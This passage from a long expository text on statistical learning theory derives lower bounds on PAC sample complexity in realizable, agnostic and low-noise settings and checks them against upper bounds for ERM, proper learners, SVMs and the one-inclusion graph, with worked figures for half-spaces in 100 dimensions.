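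With n = (d − 1)/(32ε), the average number of examples that fall on rare points is 8εn = (d − 1)/4. A sample that is not thin has more than (d − 1)/2 of them, over twice the average. By the Chernoff bound, a standard estimate for counts of independent events, a count with mean μ reaches 2μ with probability at most e^(−μ/3). Here that is e^(−(d−1)/12), which is at most e^(−1/12), or about 0.920. The sample is therefore thin with probability at least 0.0799, and the risk exceeds ε with probability at least 0.0799/7, or about 0.0114. This is more than 1/100, so the learner fails. A learner with a smaller sample also fails, because a learner with more examples could ignore some of them.

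The condition δ ≤ 1/100 arises in the last step from the case d = 2, where there is only one rare point and the Chernoff bound is weak. For d = 101, the sample is thin with probability above 0.999, and the same proof works for any δ up to 0.142.

The proof allows the learner to output any function and use random bits, so it covers improper and randomised learners. It also proves slightly more than the theorem states. *Complexity theory based lower bounds*, a set of lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, points out that the labelling depends on the learner but the probabilities of the points do not. The bound therefore holds even for a learner that knows those probabilities in advance.

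The number 8 is a compromise between risk and sample size. If the rare points have total probability cε, the average risk on a thin sample is cε/4, so c must be greater than 4 for this average to exceed ε. But the sample size in the last step becomes (d − 1)/(4cε), which shrinks as c grows. An exercise in Ngo's *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Theorem and the Double Sampling Trick* (2011) uses c = 16 and needs only Markov's inequality instead of the Chernoff bound. By Markov's inequality, the sample is thin with probability at least 1/2, so the average risk over all samples is at least half of 4ε, or 2ε. Since the risk is now capped at 16ε, it exceeds ε with probability at least 1/15. The bound on the sample size drops to (d − 1)/(64ε), but the guaranteed failure probability is over six times the 1/100 of the original theorem, and the result holds even for d = 2.

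### Expected error

A bound on the expected risk needs neither thin samples nor the reverse Markov inequality. Give each of the d − 1 rare points probability p. The sample misses a given rare point with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, the learner then mislabels it half the time on average over the labellings, and the mistake costs p. Adding up over the rare points, the average expected risk is at least

½ (d − 1) · p(1 − p)ⁿ.

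Raising p makes each mistake more expensive but also makes it more likely that the sample contains the point. The best value is 1/(n + 1), and 1/n is nearly as good and gives a tidier result:

(d − 1)/(2n) · (1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≥ (d − 1)/(2en) · (1 − 1/n).

This is the direct bound that gave an expected risk of at least 1.8 per cent for half-spaces in 100 dimensions with 1,000 examples. It requires n ≥ d − 1, since otherwise the rare points would have total probability above 1.

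A lower bound that holds for every class cannot have a constant much larger than 1/(2e). Let the domain be a set of d points, and let H consist of all labellings of it. The learner that memorises the labels it has seen and guesses the rest at random has expected risk ½ Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th point. Each term of the sum is at most 1/(en), so the expected risk is at most d/(2en) for every distribution. Some classes of the same dimension are harder. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* (2001) shows that the known upper bound in terms of n and d is within a factor 1 + o(1) of the best possible, so for those classes the lower bound from a shattered set is too small by a factor of about 2e, or 5.4.

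### From 32 to 12

Ehrenfeucht and colleagues say they did not seriously try to optimise their constants. Devroye and Lugosi improve the 32 to 12 by giving each rare point probability 1/n, as in the calculation of expected error, and by replacing the reverse Markov step with a symmetry argument.

Let U be the number of rare points that the sample misses. Given the sample, the number of these that the learner mislabels has the same distribution as the number of heads in U fair coin flips, so it is at least U/2 with probability at least 1/2. Each mistake costs 1/n. The risk is therefore at least ε with probability at least

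½ · P(U ≥ 2nε).

Suppose n ≤ (d − 1)/(12ε), so 2nε is at most (d − 1)/6. The mean of U is (d − 1)(1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is at least (d − 1)/3 when n ≥ 15. U can therefore be less than 2nε only if it falls below its mean by at least (d − 1)/6. A one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality shows that this has probability at most 9/10, so the risk is at least ε with probability at least ½ · 1/10 = 1/20. For δ ≤ 1/20, the sample complexity is at least (d − 1)/(12ε).

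Devroye and Lugosi state this bound for every ε < 1/2, but their construction again requires n ≥ d − 1, so the proof covers only ε up to 1/12.

Part of the gain comes from accounting for repeated examples. The proof with constant 32 treats every example of a rare point as if it showed a new point, so it allows an average of only (d − 1)/4 such examples. Devroye and Lugosi allow an average of d − 1 when n is at its limit, because many of these examples repeat points already seen, leaving more than a third of the rare points unseen.

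For half-spaces in 100 dimensions, the origin can serve as the heavy point and the 100 unit vectors as the rare ones. At ε = 0.01, the construction of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues gives the origin probability 0.92 and each unit vector 0.0008. In a sample of 312 examples, about 25 are unit vectors, so about 78 of the 100 unit vectors remain unseen. Mislabelling half of those gives an error of about 3 per cent, well above the target of 1 per cent. The theorem gives a minimum of 313 examples, which rises to 834 with the constant 12.

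Both figures are conservative because their proofs must also work when d is small. In Devroye and Lugosi's family with d = 101, about 18 rare points on average are both unseen and mislabelled. With 833 examples, nine mistakes push the risk above 1 per cent, and a direct calculation for the random labelling shows that this happens with probability above 0.99. With 1,800 examples, it takes 18 or 19 mistakes, and the probability is still about one half. As d grows, the ratio of U to its mean of about (d − 1)/e concentrates around 1, so the same argument works with any constant above 2e in place of 12.

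### Counting bits

The rare-points family also supports a proof by mutual information, similar to arguments that use Fano's inequality. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) presents it as preparation for the case where learners receive quantum states as examples. In this proof, the rare points have total probability 4ε, and their random labels carry d − 1 bits of uncertainty. An example of the heavy point gives no information about these labels, and an example of a rare point gives at most one bit, so n examples provide at most 4εn bits on average.

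A classifier with risk at most ε is wrong on at most a quarter of the rare points. The number of labellings that differ from a given one in at most a quarter of the places is at most 2^(0.811(d−1)), so a successful learner must have removed at least 0.189(d − 1) bits of uncertainty. Allowing for a failure probability δ gives

n ≥ ( 0.189(1 − δ)(d − 1) − h(δ) ) / (4ε),

where h(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the learner succeeds. For d = 101 and ε = δ = 0.01 this is about 465. The method avoids any estimate of how often samples are thin, and it covers every δ below 1/2, provided d is large enough for the right-hand side to be positive.

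### The price of confidence

None of the bounds so far grows as δ shrinks. Two hypotheses are enough to prove the missing log(1/δ) term.

Take two hypotheses that agree at a point a and differ at a point b. Give b a probability just above ε and a the rest, and let a coin flip decide which hypothesis is the target. With probability close to (1 − ε)ⁿ, the sample contains only copies of a. It then looks the same for both targets, so the learner mislabels b with probability 1/2, and its risk exceeds ε. On at least one of the two targets, the failure probability is therefore at least about ½(1 − ε)ⁿ. Keeping this at or below δ requires

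n ≥ log(1/(2δ)) / log(1/(1 − ε)),

which is close to (1/ε) · log(1/(2δ)) for small ε. At ε = δ = 0.01 the bound is about 389 examples, and every further tenfold reduction in δ adds about 229.

Blumer and colleagues prove this term for deterministic learners, for which the factor 1/2 disappears. A deterministic learner gives b the same label whenever the sample contains only a, so it must be wrong for one of the two targets. This raises the requirement to about 458 examples. Guessing b's label at random lowers it by 69, so a bound for all learners has to use the smaller figure.

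Any class with d ≥ 2 contains a suitable pair of hypotheses, because a and b can be two points of a shattered set. Many classes of dimension 1 also contain such a pair. For example, thresholds with cut-offs at 0.5 and 2 agree at 0 and differ at 1. The rare-points theorem gives no useful bound for thresholds, because the factor d − 1 is zero, but the two-hypothesis argument still shows that a learner needs on the order of 1/ε examples.

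The table compares the arguments for half-spaces in 100 dimensions with ε = δ = 0.01.

| Argument | Probability of the hard points | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mass (Blumer and colleagues) | 1 in total | 97 |
| Rare points (Ehrenfeucht and colleagues) | 8ε in total | 313 |
| Two hypotheses and a random target | just above ε | about 389 |
| Counting bits | 4ε in total | about 465 |
| Rare points (Devroye and Lugosi) | 1/n each | 834 |

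A learner needs at least as many examples as the largest of these lower bounds. With d = 101, the confidence term exceeds 834 only when δ is below about 0.0001. Together, the dimension and confidence terms give a lower bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, found a learner that matches this bound up to a constant factor.

### Noise-free labels that no hypothesis fits

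Labels can be free of noise without being realizable. For example, a detailed medical scan may determine whether an abnormality is present even though no classifier in H expresses the rule. Ben-David and colleagues study this case, in which each point has one fixed label but L* may be positive. Their lower bound combines a heavy point, rare points and slightly biased coins.

The bound depends on the diameter K of the class, the largest number of points on which two hypotheses in H disagree. In the hardest classes used in the proof, K rare points form d equal blocks, and every hypothesis is constant on each block. Each block has a hidden direction, which is the label, 1 or 0, that is more common there. A coin with bias γ in that direction sets each point's label once, and the label then stays fixed. If the rare points have total probability q, the best hypothesis has error lower by order qγ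 than one that gets the directions wrong, so the proof sets q to a multiple of ε/γ.

The sample must then be small enough to meet two conditions, stated here up to constants.

- The learner can memorise the labels it sees, which could outweigh the advantage of the best hypothesis. To prevent this, it must see at most about a fraction γ of the rare points, so nq ≤ γK, or n ≤ Kγ²/ε.
- Each rare point it sees gives information of order γ² about the direction of its block. To keep the d directions hidden, the total must stay below d, so nqγ² ≤ d, or n ≤ d/(εγ).

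A larger bias relaxes the first condition and tightens the second. The two limits are equal when γ = (d/K)^(1/3), which gives a lower bound of order

K^(1/3) · d^(2/3) / ε.

Ben-David and colleagues prove an upper bound that matches this up to logarithmic factors and additional terms in δ. When K equals d, the formula gives d/ε, the realizable rate. When K reaches the order of d/ε³, the required bias has shrunk to about ε, the rare points hold a constant share of the probability, and the formula gives d/ε², the rate for noisy labels. For any class of infinite diameter, such as half-spaces, earlier work by Ben-David and Ruth Urner gave a lower bound of order log(1/δ)/ε². So even with fixed labels, half-spaces cannot be learned at the 1/ε rate when the target may lie outside the class.

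## Proving the bound when labels are noisy

In the realizable setting, one example of a point reveals its label. With noisy labels, a learner may see the same point a hundred times and still not know which label is more likely. Points that the learner has seen often can therefore still make a family of distributions hard to learn, and the best choice is to give the points equal mass, which gave only a weak bound in the realizable setting.

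### A coin on every point

Let H shatter x₁, …, x_d, and give each of these points probability 1/d. For each point x_j, flip a fair coin to choose the better label b_j. Each time x_j appears in the data, its label is independently b_j with probability ½ + γ and the other label with probability ½ − γ. The possible choices of better labels give 2^d distributions. For each distribution, H contains a hypothesis that picks the better label at all d points. No classifier has lower risk, so L* = ½ − γ.

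As with the two coins, predicting the less likely label at a point raises the probability of error there by 2γ. Each point has probability 1/d, so the excess risk is 2γ/d times the number of points where the learner predicts the less likely label.

How often must a learner choose wrongly at x_j? Examples of the other points carry no information about b_j. Suppose the sample contains k examples of x_j. For one flip, the affinity of the two possible coins is √(1 − 4γ²), so for k flips it is (1 − 4γ²)^(k/2). Total variation is at most √(1 − affinity²), a slightly sharper form of the conversion from Hellinger distance used earlier. Hence

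TV ≤ √( 1 − (1 − 4γ²)^k ) ≤ 2γ√k,

where the last step uses (1 − 4γ²)^k ≥ 1 − 4γ²k. Averaged over the two values of b_j, the learner is wrong with probability at least ½(1 − 2γ√k).

The count k varies from sample to sample, with mean n/d. Because the square root is concave, the mean of √k is at most √(n/d). Adding up over the d points, the average expected excess risk is at least

d · (2γ/d) · ½(1 − 2γ√(n/d)) = γ(1 − 2γ√(n/d)).

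The best choice is γ = ¼√(d/n), which gives

Mₙ(H) ≥ 0.125·√(d/n).

This needs n ≥ d/4, since γ cannot exceed ½. Kontorovich and Pinelis obtain the same bound from a different estimate of the coin's error probability and extend it to n ≥ 3d/41. The bound can't hold for n < d/16 because it would exceed ½, and a learner that guesses every label by a fair coin flip never has expected excess risk above ½.

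The argument is an instance of Assouad's method, so the bound holds for improper and randomised learners, and even for a learner that knows γ and the masses.

For half-spaces in 100 dimensions, d = 101. With 10,000 examples, each point appears about 99 times and γ is 0.025, so the better label appears 52.5 per cent of the time. A majority vote over 99 such labels picks the wrong one in about 31 per cent of cases. The proof guarantees that any learner picks the wrong one in at least 25 per cent of cases, which gives a lower bound of 1.26 per cent on the expected excess risk.

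### Why noise turns d/n into √(d/n)

A learner needs about 1/γ² flips to detect a bias of γ. With n/d flips at each point, it can't reliably detect biases smaller than about √(d/n). The d points together have probability 1, so wrong choices at a constant fraction of them raise the error about √(d/n) above the minimum. Without noise, the learner doesn't know a point's label only if the sample misses the point. A point that is likely to be missed has probability at most about 1/n, so d such points have a total probability of at most about d/n.

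The same difference appears when a learner compares two hypotheses by counting their errors on the sample. If their risks differ by ε, the counts differ by nε on average. The gap between the counts also fluctuates by chance, and only examples on which the hypotheses disagree contribute to this fluctuation. If they disagree with probability D, the fluctuation is about √(nD). In the realizable setting, a hypothesis with risk ε disagrees with the target with probability exactly ε, so nε exceeds the fluctuation √(nε) once n is above about 1/ε. In the noisy family, two hypotheses may disagree on half of all objects although their risks differ by only ε. The fluctuation is then √n, up to a constant, and nε exceeds it only after about 1/ε² examples.

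### The exact constant

The constant 0.125 is too low because ½(1 − 2γ√k) understates how often the learner chooses wrongly. When k is large, a majority vote over k flips errs with probability close to Φ(−2γ√k), where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Write z for 2γ√(n/d). The expected excess risk of voting at every point is then about

z · Φ(−z) · √(d/n).

The factor z · Φ(−z) is largest at z ≈ 0.752, where it equals 0.16997. Kontorovich and Pinelis prove that, as n/d grows, the best lower bound valid for every class of dimension d approaches 0.16997·√(d/n). No larger constant is possible, because the class of all labellings of d points has this minimax risk in the limit.

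For that class they also identify a minimax learner at every sample size, which takes a separate vote at each point. If the vote is tied, it uses the label of the first example seen there, and if the sample contains no example of the point, it flips a fair coin. Under a uniform prior on the better labels, this rule minimises the average excess risk. Its expected excess risk is also the same for every choice of better labels, so its worst case equals its average, and no learner can have a worst case below that average. Every ERM learner for this class also votes point by point and can differ from this rule only on ties and unseen points. This difference raises its worst-case expected excess risk by at most an amount of order d/n, which is negligible next to √(d/n) when n/d is large.

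When n/d is large, these learners do worst if the d points have equal probability. A point of probability p receives about np labels, so a bias of order 1/√(np) can go undetected, which adds excess error of order p/√(np) = √(p/n). The square root is concave, so the sum of these errors over the d points is largest when the points share the probability equally. In the realizable setting, the corresponding expected error is ½p(1 − p)ⁿ, which peaks near p = 1/n, so rare points are the better choice for the lower bound.

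The limit is accurate even for small samples. With d = 2 and five examples, the constant in their lower bound is already 0.1676. When n is at most d/2, however, their simplest bound is ½(1 − n/d), which comes from setting the bias γ to ½, so that the labels have no noise. This is the equal-mass bound of Blumer and colleagues. Noise gives a stronger bound only when the sample is large enough to include a good share of the points.

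For d = 101, an expected excess risk of 1 per cent requires about 29,200 examples according to the exact constant and about 15,800 according to the simpler proof. Some classes of dimension 101 may need more, since the class of all labellings is the easiest class of that dimension. Kontorovich and Pinelis think current methods cannot determine the exact constant for the hardest class.

### From expected excess risk to the probability of failure

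The figure of 29,200 is based on excess risk averaged over samples, so it isn't directly comparable with a bound in terms of ε and δ. On the member of the family where it does worst, the vote learner at this sample size mislabels an average of about 23 of the 101 points, so its expected excess risk is 1 per cent. But its excess risk exceeds 1 per cent in about half of all samples, so it is far from meeting a target of ε = δ = 0.01.

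Conversely, a learner that keeps its excess risk below 1 per cent in 99 per cent of samples may do very badly in the rest. If we know only that excess risk never exceeds 1, its expectation could be as high as 1.99 per cent. The bound on the expectation then guarantees only that such a learner needs about 7,400 examples.

On the noisy family, though, the excess risk never exceeds 2γ, which is about 4.4 per cent in this example. The reverse Markov inequality therefore loses much less. Kontorovich and Pinelis use it to improve what was then the best bound of this kind, from a textbook by Martin Anthony and Peter Bartlett. For n ≥ 12.8d, that bound gives every learner an excess risk above √(d/(320n)), with probability at least 1/64, on some distribution. Kontorovich and Pinelis raise the probability to 0.238 or, if it stays at 1/64, lower the 320 to 41.3. For d = 101, ε = 0.01 and any δ below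 1/64, the second change raises the minimum sample size from about 3,200 to about 24,500. (*Understanding Machine Learning* prints a better constant than either, but it comes from a mistake in the calculation.)

### The price of confidence

Any two hypotheses in H that differ at some point x are enough to prove the log(1/δ) term. The distribution puts all its probability on x, and the label of x is 1 with probability either 1/2 + γ or 1/2 − γ, where 2γ is just above ε. A learner that chooses the less likely label has excess risk 2γ, which is above ε.

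The two error probabilities of a test add up to at least the sum of min(p₀(s), p₁(s)) over all samples s. Devroye and Lugosi use an inequality of Le Cam's for such sums:

Σ min(p₀(s), p₁(s)) ≥ ½ ( Σ √(p₀(s) p₁(s)) )².

The sum on the right is the affinity, which for n flips equals (1 − 4γ²)^(n/2). At least one of the two error probabilities is therefore ¼(1 − 4γ²)ⁿ or more. Since 2γ can be as close to ε as we like, keeping both at or below δ requires

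n ≥ log(1/(4δ)) / log(1/(1 − ε²)) ≈ (1/ε²) · log(1/(4δ)).

At ε = δ = 0.01 the bound is about 32,200 examples, and every further tenfold reduction in δ adds about 23,000. Without noise, these figures were 389 and 229. A majority vote needs about 54,000 examples here, so the bound is too low by a factor of less than two.

With d = 101, the confidence term is larger than the 24,500 examples required by the dimension term. The confidence term applies to any class with at least two hypotheses, even the class of two constant classifiers. The larger of the two requirements gives a lower bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² on the agnostic sample complexity.

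### Holding L* fixed

The worst distributions so far have L* close to ½. With d = 101 and 10,000 examples, L* is 0.475, so even the best hypothesis is hardly better than guessing. A lower bound is more informative if it also covers problems on which the best hypothesis has a low error rate.

Devroye and Lugosi get such a bound by combining the noisy coins with a heavy point. They use d − 1 noisy points of equal mass, with total probability q, and put the remaining probability on one point whose label is free of noise. The best hypothesis errs only on the noisy points, so

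L* = q(½ − γ).

Each noisy point now receives nq/(d − 1) examples on average. Repeating the calculation for equal masses gives an expected excess risk of at least qγ(1 − 2γ√(nq/(d − 1))), and the choice γ = ¼√((d − 1)/(nq)) turns this into

expected excess risk ≥ ⅛·√( q(d − 1)/n ).

The more probability the noisy points have, the larger the bound. How large q can be depends on L*. With this choice of γ,

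L* = q/2 − ¼√( q(d − 1)/n ),

which rises from 0 at q = (d − 1)/(4n) to ½ − ¼√((d − 1)/n) at q = 1. For every value of L* in this range, then, some q gives a hard family with exactly that L*.

Two simpler bounds follow. Since q is at least 2L*, the expected excess risk is at least 0.176·√(L*(d − 1)/n). Since q is also at least (d − 1)/(4n), the expected excess risk is at least (d − 1)/(16n). The second bound is larger when L* is below a constant multiple of d/n. At L* = 0, the bias γ is ½, so each coin always lands on the same side and the family is a realizable one with rare points.

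The table follows this change for d = 101 and n = 10,000.

| L* | Total probability of the noisy points | Examples per noisy point | Frequency of the better label | Lower bound on expected excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.25 | 100% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 2.8 | 64.8% | 0.21% |
| 10% | 22.4% | 22 | 55.3% | 0.59% |
| 25% | 53.7% | 54 | 53.4% | 0.92% |
| 47.5% | 100% | 100 | 52.5% | 1.25% |

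Devroye and Lugosi's own theorem gives the same two rates with much smaller constants. For fixed L* and large n, their bound is √(L*(d − 1)/(8n)) · (1 − 2/n)^(2n), where the last factor tends to e⁻⁴, about 0.018. When L* is small, the bound is 2(d − 1)/n · (1 − 8/n)^(2n), where the last factor tends to e⁻¹⁶, about one in nine million. They remark that the constants could be tightened, but the expressions would be more complicated.

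The difficulty disappears when L* is exactly ½, because a learner that ignores the data and guesses by fair coin flips has risk ½ on every distribution, so its excess risk is 0. The hardest problems have L* slightly below ½, by an amount of order √(d/n).

For the confidence term at fixed L*, Devroye and Lugosi pair each choice of better labels with its complement, in which every noisy point has the opposite better label. Whatever a classifier does, it is wrong on at least half of the noisy points for one of the two. Le Cam's inequality then gives, for ε ≤ L* ≤ ¼,

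n ≥ ( L*/(4ε²) ) · log(1/(4δ)).

At L* = ε this becomes log(1/(4δ))/(4ε), which has the form of the noise-free confidence term. Mathiasen and colleagues note that these results together give a lower bound that matches the rate of their improper learner at every L*. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024) show in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* that ERM and every other proper learner fall short of that rate by a factor of √log(1/L*).

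### Labels that are never close to a coin flip

All these noisy families rely on labels that are nearly fair coin flips when n is large. Learning is much faster if the labels are noisy but one label is clearly more likely for every object.

Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning*, make this precise with two conditions. First, H contains the best possible classifier, which picks the likelier label of every object. Second, for some number h between 0 and 1, the likelier label of every object has probability at least (1 + h)/2. This second condition, usually called bounded noise, rules out all noise if h = 1 and nothing if h = 0. Balcan and Haghtalab (2020), in *Noise in Classification*, motivate it with crowdsourced data, where one might believe that most people would label any given item correctly.

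The condition stops the bias γ from falling below h/2. A coin with this bias gives itself away after about 1/h² flips, so to stay hidden the noisy points have to be rare. Setting γ = h/2 in the relation γ = ¼√((d − 1)/(nq)) gives q = (d − 1)/(4nh²), so each noisy point appears about 1/(4h²) times in the sample. The lower bound ⅛√(q(d − 1)/n) then becomes

(d − 1)/(16nh).

This requires q ≤ 1, that is, h ≥ ½√((d − 1)/n). For smaller h, the family with q = 1 satisfies the condition, and the bound remains of order √(d/n). Massart and Nédélec prove that, for d ≥ 2 and n ≥ d, the minimax risk is at least a constant times the smaller of d/(nh) and √(d/n). They use the same construction with slightly different masses, and their constant is 1/54 instead of the 1/16 obtained above.

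With d = 101, n = 10,000 and h = ½, so that the better label always has probability at least 75 per cent, the lower bound is 0.125 per cent. The bound in the table for L* = 25 per cent is 0.92 per cent. L* is also 25 per cent in a problem that meets the h = ½ condition, if every object has the wrong label exactly 25 per cent of the time. Massart and Nédélec draw this comparison to show that fixing L* can be too pessimistic. The difficulty of a problem depends on the probability of objects whose labels are close to fair coin flips, and L* does not determine that probability.

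Comparing error counts shows why learners can benefit from bounded noise. Each object on which a classifier disagrees with the best one then adds at least h times its probability to the excess risk, so a classifier with excess risk ε disagrees with the best one with probability at most ε/h. The difference nε in their error counts must exceed a fluctuation of only √(nε/h), which happens once n is about 1/(hε). Balcan and Haghtalab use this argument to get a sample size of order (d + log(1/δ))/(hε) for ERM.

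That formula leaves out a logarithm. The upper bound that Massart and Nédélec prove for ERM, when h ≥ √(d/n), is of order

(d/(nh)) · (1 + log(nh²/d)),

and they show that some classes need the logarithmic factor. Suppose that for some D and every N ≥ 4D, there are N points from which hypotheses in H can pick out every subset of size D. Give the N points equal probability, and let the better label be 1 on D of them and 0 on the others.

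- There are enough such subsets, any two of them differing in more than D/2 points, for a learner to need information of order D · log(N/D) to find the right one.
- If h is not close to 1, n examples provide information of order at most nh²D/N, because any two of the distributions differ on at most 2D of the N points.
- A wrong subset costs an excess risk of order hD/N.

The learner fails when N · log(N/D) is at least of order nh². The smallest such N is of order nh²/log(nh²/D), up to a constant inside the logarithm, and it gives an excess risk of order (D/(nh)) · log(nh²/D).

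Half-spaces satisfy the condition. In k dimensions, for every N there are N points such that half-spaces can pick out every subset of at most k/2 of them, so D can be 50 in 100 dimensions. The class of all labellings of d points does not satisfy the condition, and for that class ERM attains the rate d/(nh) without a logarithmic factor. So under bounded noise, two classes with the same VC dimension can have rates that differ by more than a constant factor, unlike in the realizable and agnostic settings.

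The refined lower bound also contains a factor 1 − h. Massart and Nédélec define minimax risk over proper learners only, and they do not know whether the factor is necessary. A lower bound for improper learners needs some such factor, because these learners can attain the rate d/n when h = 1.

The assumption that H contains the best classifier also matters. When labels are noise-free but no half-space fits them, the second condition holds with h = 1, yet Ben-David and Urner's bound rules out the 1/ε rate.

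### Tsybakov's noise condition

Bounded noise is a strict assumption. Let η(x) be the probability that object x has label 1. If η changes continuously from 0 to 1 across the space of objects, it passes through ½ somewhere, and near that boundary the labels are almost fair coin flips. Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov proposed a weaker condition, which allows such objects as long as they are rare:

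P( |2η(x) − 1| ≤ t ) ≤ C · t^α for every t > 0.

|2η(x) − 1| is 0 when the label of x is a fair coin flip and 1 when the label has no noise. A larger α means that fewer objects have labels close to a fair coin flip, and bounded noise is the limit as α goes to infinity.

The condition again limits how much a good classifier can disagree with the best one. Suppose they disagree with probability D. At most C·t^α of this probability lies on objects with |2η(x) − 1| ≤ t, and the rest costs more than t per unit of probability. The excess risk is therefore at least t(D − C·t^α). Choosing t so that C·t^α = D/2 makes this a constant times D^θ, where θ = (1 + α)/α. *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning* starts from an inequality of this kind: the excess risk is at least (hD)^θ for every classifier in H. If H also contains the best classifier of all and h ≥ (d/n)^(1/(2θ)), ERM has an expected excess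 risk of order at most

( d(1 + log(nh^(2θ)/d)) / (nh) )^(θ/(2θ − 1)).

In terms of α, the exponent θ/(2θ − 1) equals (1 + α)/(2 + α). As α grows from near 0, the exponent rises from about ½ (the agnostic value) towards 1 (the realizable value).

The family with a heavy point gives a matching lower bound, apart from the logarithm. Take C = 1. On the noisy points |2η(x) − 1| is 2γ, so the condition allows them a total probability of q = (2γ)^α. Combining this with γ = ¼√((d − 1)/(nq)) gives

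(2γ)^(2 + α) = (d − 1)/(4n),

and the lower bound ⅛√(q(d − 1)/n) becomes

¼ · ( (d − 1)/(4n) )^((1 + α)/(2 + α)).

With d = 101, n = 10,000 and α = 1, the noisy points have a total probability of 13.6 per cent, and each one's more likely label appears 56.8 per cent of the time. The expected excess risk is then at least 0.46 per cent. The same calculation without a noise condition gave a lower bound of 1.25 per cent.

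A learner can benefit from low noise without knowing h or α. *Margin-adaptive model selection in statistical learning* (2008) treats bounded noise and Tsybakov's condition as cases of one requirement, that a classifier's excess risk be at least some increasing function of its distance from the best classifier. ERM does not use this function, but its excess risk still adapts to it. The requirement only has to hold for classifiers in the class that ERM searches, so a small class may allow a fast rate even when the requirement is weak or fails outside it.

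## Checking that the bound is tight

A correct lower bound can still be far below the minimax risk. To check, we compare it with an upper bound, which is a limit on the risk of some particular learner that holds for every admissible distribution. The minimax risk lies between the two bounds. If they agree up to a constant factor, no harder family of distributions or better learner can change the rate. If they differ by more than that, a harder family may raise the lower bound, or a better learner or a sharper analysis of the same learner may reduce the upper bound.

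All three happened in the realizable setting. The equal-mass family was too easy, so in 1989 Ehrenfeucht and colleagues replaced it with a family that uses rare points. A factor of log(1/ε) still separated their bound from the guarantee for ERM. This gap was due to ERM itself, and nobody found a learner without the extra factor until 2015. A far simpler learner also avoids the factor, but its analysis was too loose to show this until June 2026.

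### The guarantee for any consistent hypothesis

In the realizable setting, ERM outputs a consistent hypothesis, meaning one with no errors on the sample. How likely is it that some consistent hypothesis has risk above ε? The classical proof draws n further examples, for the sake of the argument only. A hypothesis with risk above ε probably makes at least εn/2 errors on them. The 2n examples together then contain at least εn/2 errors, all in the second half. If we shuffle the examples between the halves, this happens with probability at most 2^(−εn/2) for any one labelling. Hypotheses in H can label 2n points in at most (2en/d)^d ways, so the probability that some consistent hypothesis has risk above ε is at most

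2 · (2en/d)^d · 2^(−εn/2).

This falls below δ once n is of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. For half-spaces in 100 dimensions, with d = 101 and ε = δ = 0.01, reaching that point takes about 282,000 examples. The best lower bound so far was 834 examples.

The logarithm comes from summing over all the labellings, whose number grows with n. For some classes, a sharper analysis cannot remove it, although sums of this kind are often loose.

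### Rare points that a consistent learner overlooks

Suppose examples are drawn uniformly from N points, and H contains every classifier that assigns label 1 to at most d of them. This class has VC dimension d. Suppose also that the true label is always 0, and that an ERM learner assigns label 1 to as many unseen points as H allows. The learner has risk d/N as long as at least d points are unseen. After n examples, about N·e^(−n/N) points remain unseen, and this number falls to d only when n reaches N·log(N/d). With N just below d/ε, the risk therefore stays above ε until n is about (d/ε)·log(1/ε). For d = 101 and N = 10,000, the learner still has a risk of 1.01 per cent after almost 46,000 examples.

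A more cautious learner labels a point 1 only if it has seen that point with label 1. Its output is also consistent and lies in H. It errs only on unseen points whose true label is 1, and there are at most d of these, so its expected risk is at most d/(en), or 0.08 per cent at the same sample size. For this class, then, the logarithm comes from a bad choice among consistent hypotheses.

### Proper learners and the Helly number

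For other classes, every proper learner needs the extra logarithmic factor. Let H contain N classifiers on N points, each giving label 1 to a different point and 0 to the rest. Pick one point at random, give it probability zero, and let the target be the classifier that labels it 1. The other N − 1 points are equally likely. Every hypothesis except the target mislabels one of them, so it has risk 1/(N − 1). If ε is just below this value, a proper learner must find the target, and it cannot do so reliably until the sample contains nearly all the other points. Collecting them all takes about N·log N examples, which is of order (1/ε)·log(1/ε). An improper learner can label every point 0, which has zero risk, without seeing any examples.

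In *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) identify the property responsible as the dual Helly number of H. This is the smallest k such that every set of labelled examples that no hypothesis fits has a subset of at most k examples that no hypothesis fits. In the class just described, no hypothesis labels all N points 0, but some hypothesis labels any given N − 1 of them 0, so k = N. Adding the classifier that outputs 0 everywhere reduces k to 2.

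Apart from technical conditions on infinite collections, a proper learner can attain the optimal dependence on ε exactly when k is finite. Bousquet and colleagues give a proper learner that needs a number of examples of order

k² · (d log k + log(1/δ))/ε.

It trains several classifiers from H and looks for one hypothesis that agrees with their majority vote at every point where fewer than one in k of them dissents. Such a hypothesis exists because, for any k of those points, at least one of the classifiers agrees with the majority at all k. Some hypothesis in H therefore fits any k of the majority's labels, and by the definition of k, some hypothesis then fits them all. When k is infinite, proper learners can need more examples. For every d there is a class of VC dimension d with infinite k on which every proper learner needs at least order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples.

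Half-spaces have k = d + 1, and a familiar proper learner is optimal for them. The support vector machine (SVM) picks the separating half-space with the widest margin. This half-space depends on at most d of the examples, and removing any other example leaves it unchanged. Now draw n + 1 examples and hold one out at random. An SVM trained on the rest can mislabel the held-out example only if it is one of those d, so the expected risk is at most d/(n + 1). Vapnik and Chervonenkis asked in 1974 whether an equally good bound holds with high probability. Bousquet and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk is below

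2(d ln 4 + ln(1/δ))/(n − 2d).

In 100 dimensions, with ε = δ = 0.01, about 29,100 examples are enough, roughly a tenth of what the general guarantee requires.

### The one-inclusion graph

For arbitrary classes, the first learner whose error bound has no logarithmic factor also came from holding out one example. David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced it in 1988. The learner uses a graph whose vertices are the labellings that hypotheses in H give to n + 1 points. An edge joins two labellings that differ at exactly one point, and the learner assigns each edge a direction in advance. Given every label but one, it predicts the missing label from the only labelling that fits or, if two fit, from the one that the edge between them points to.

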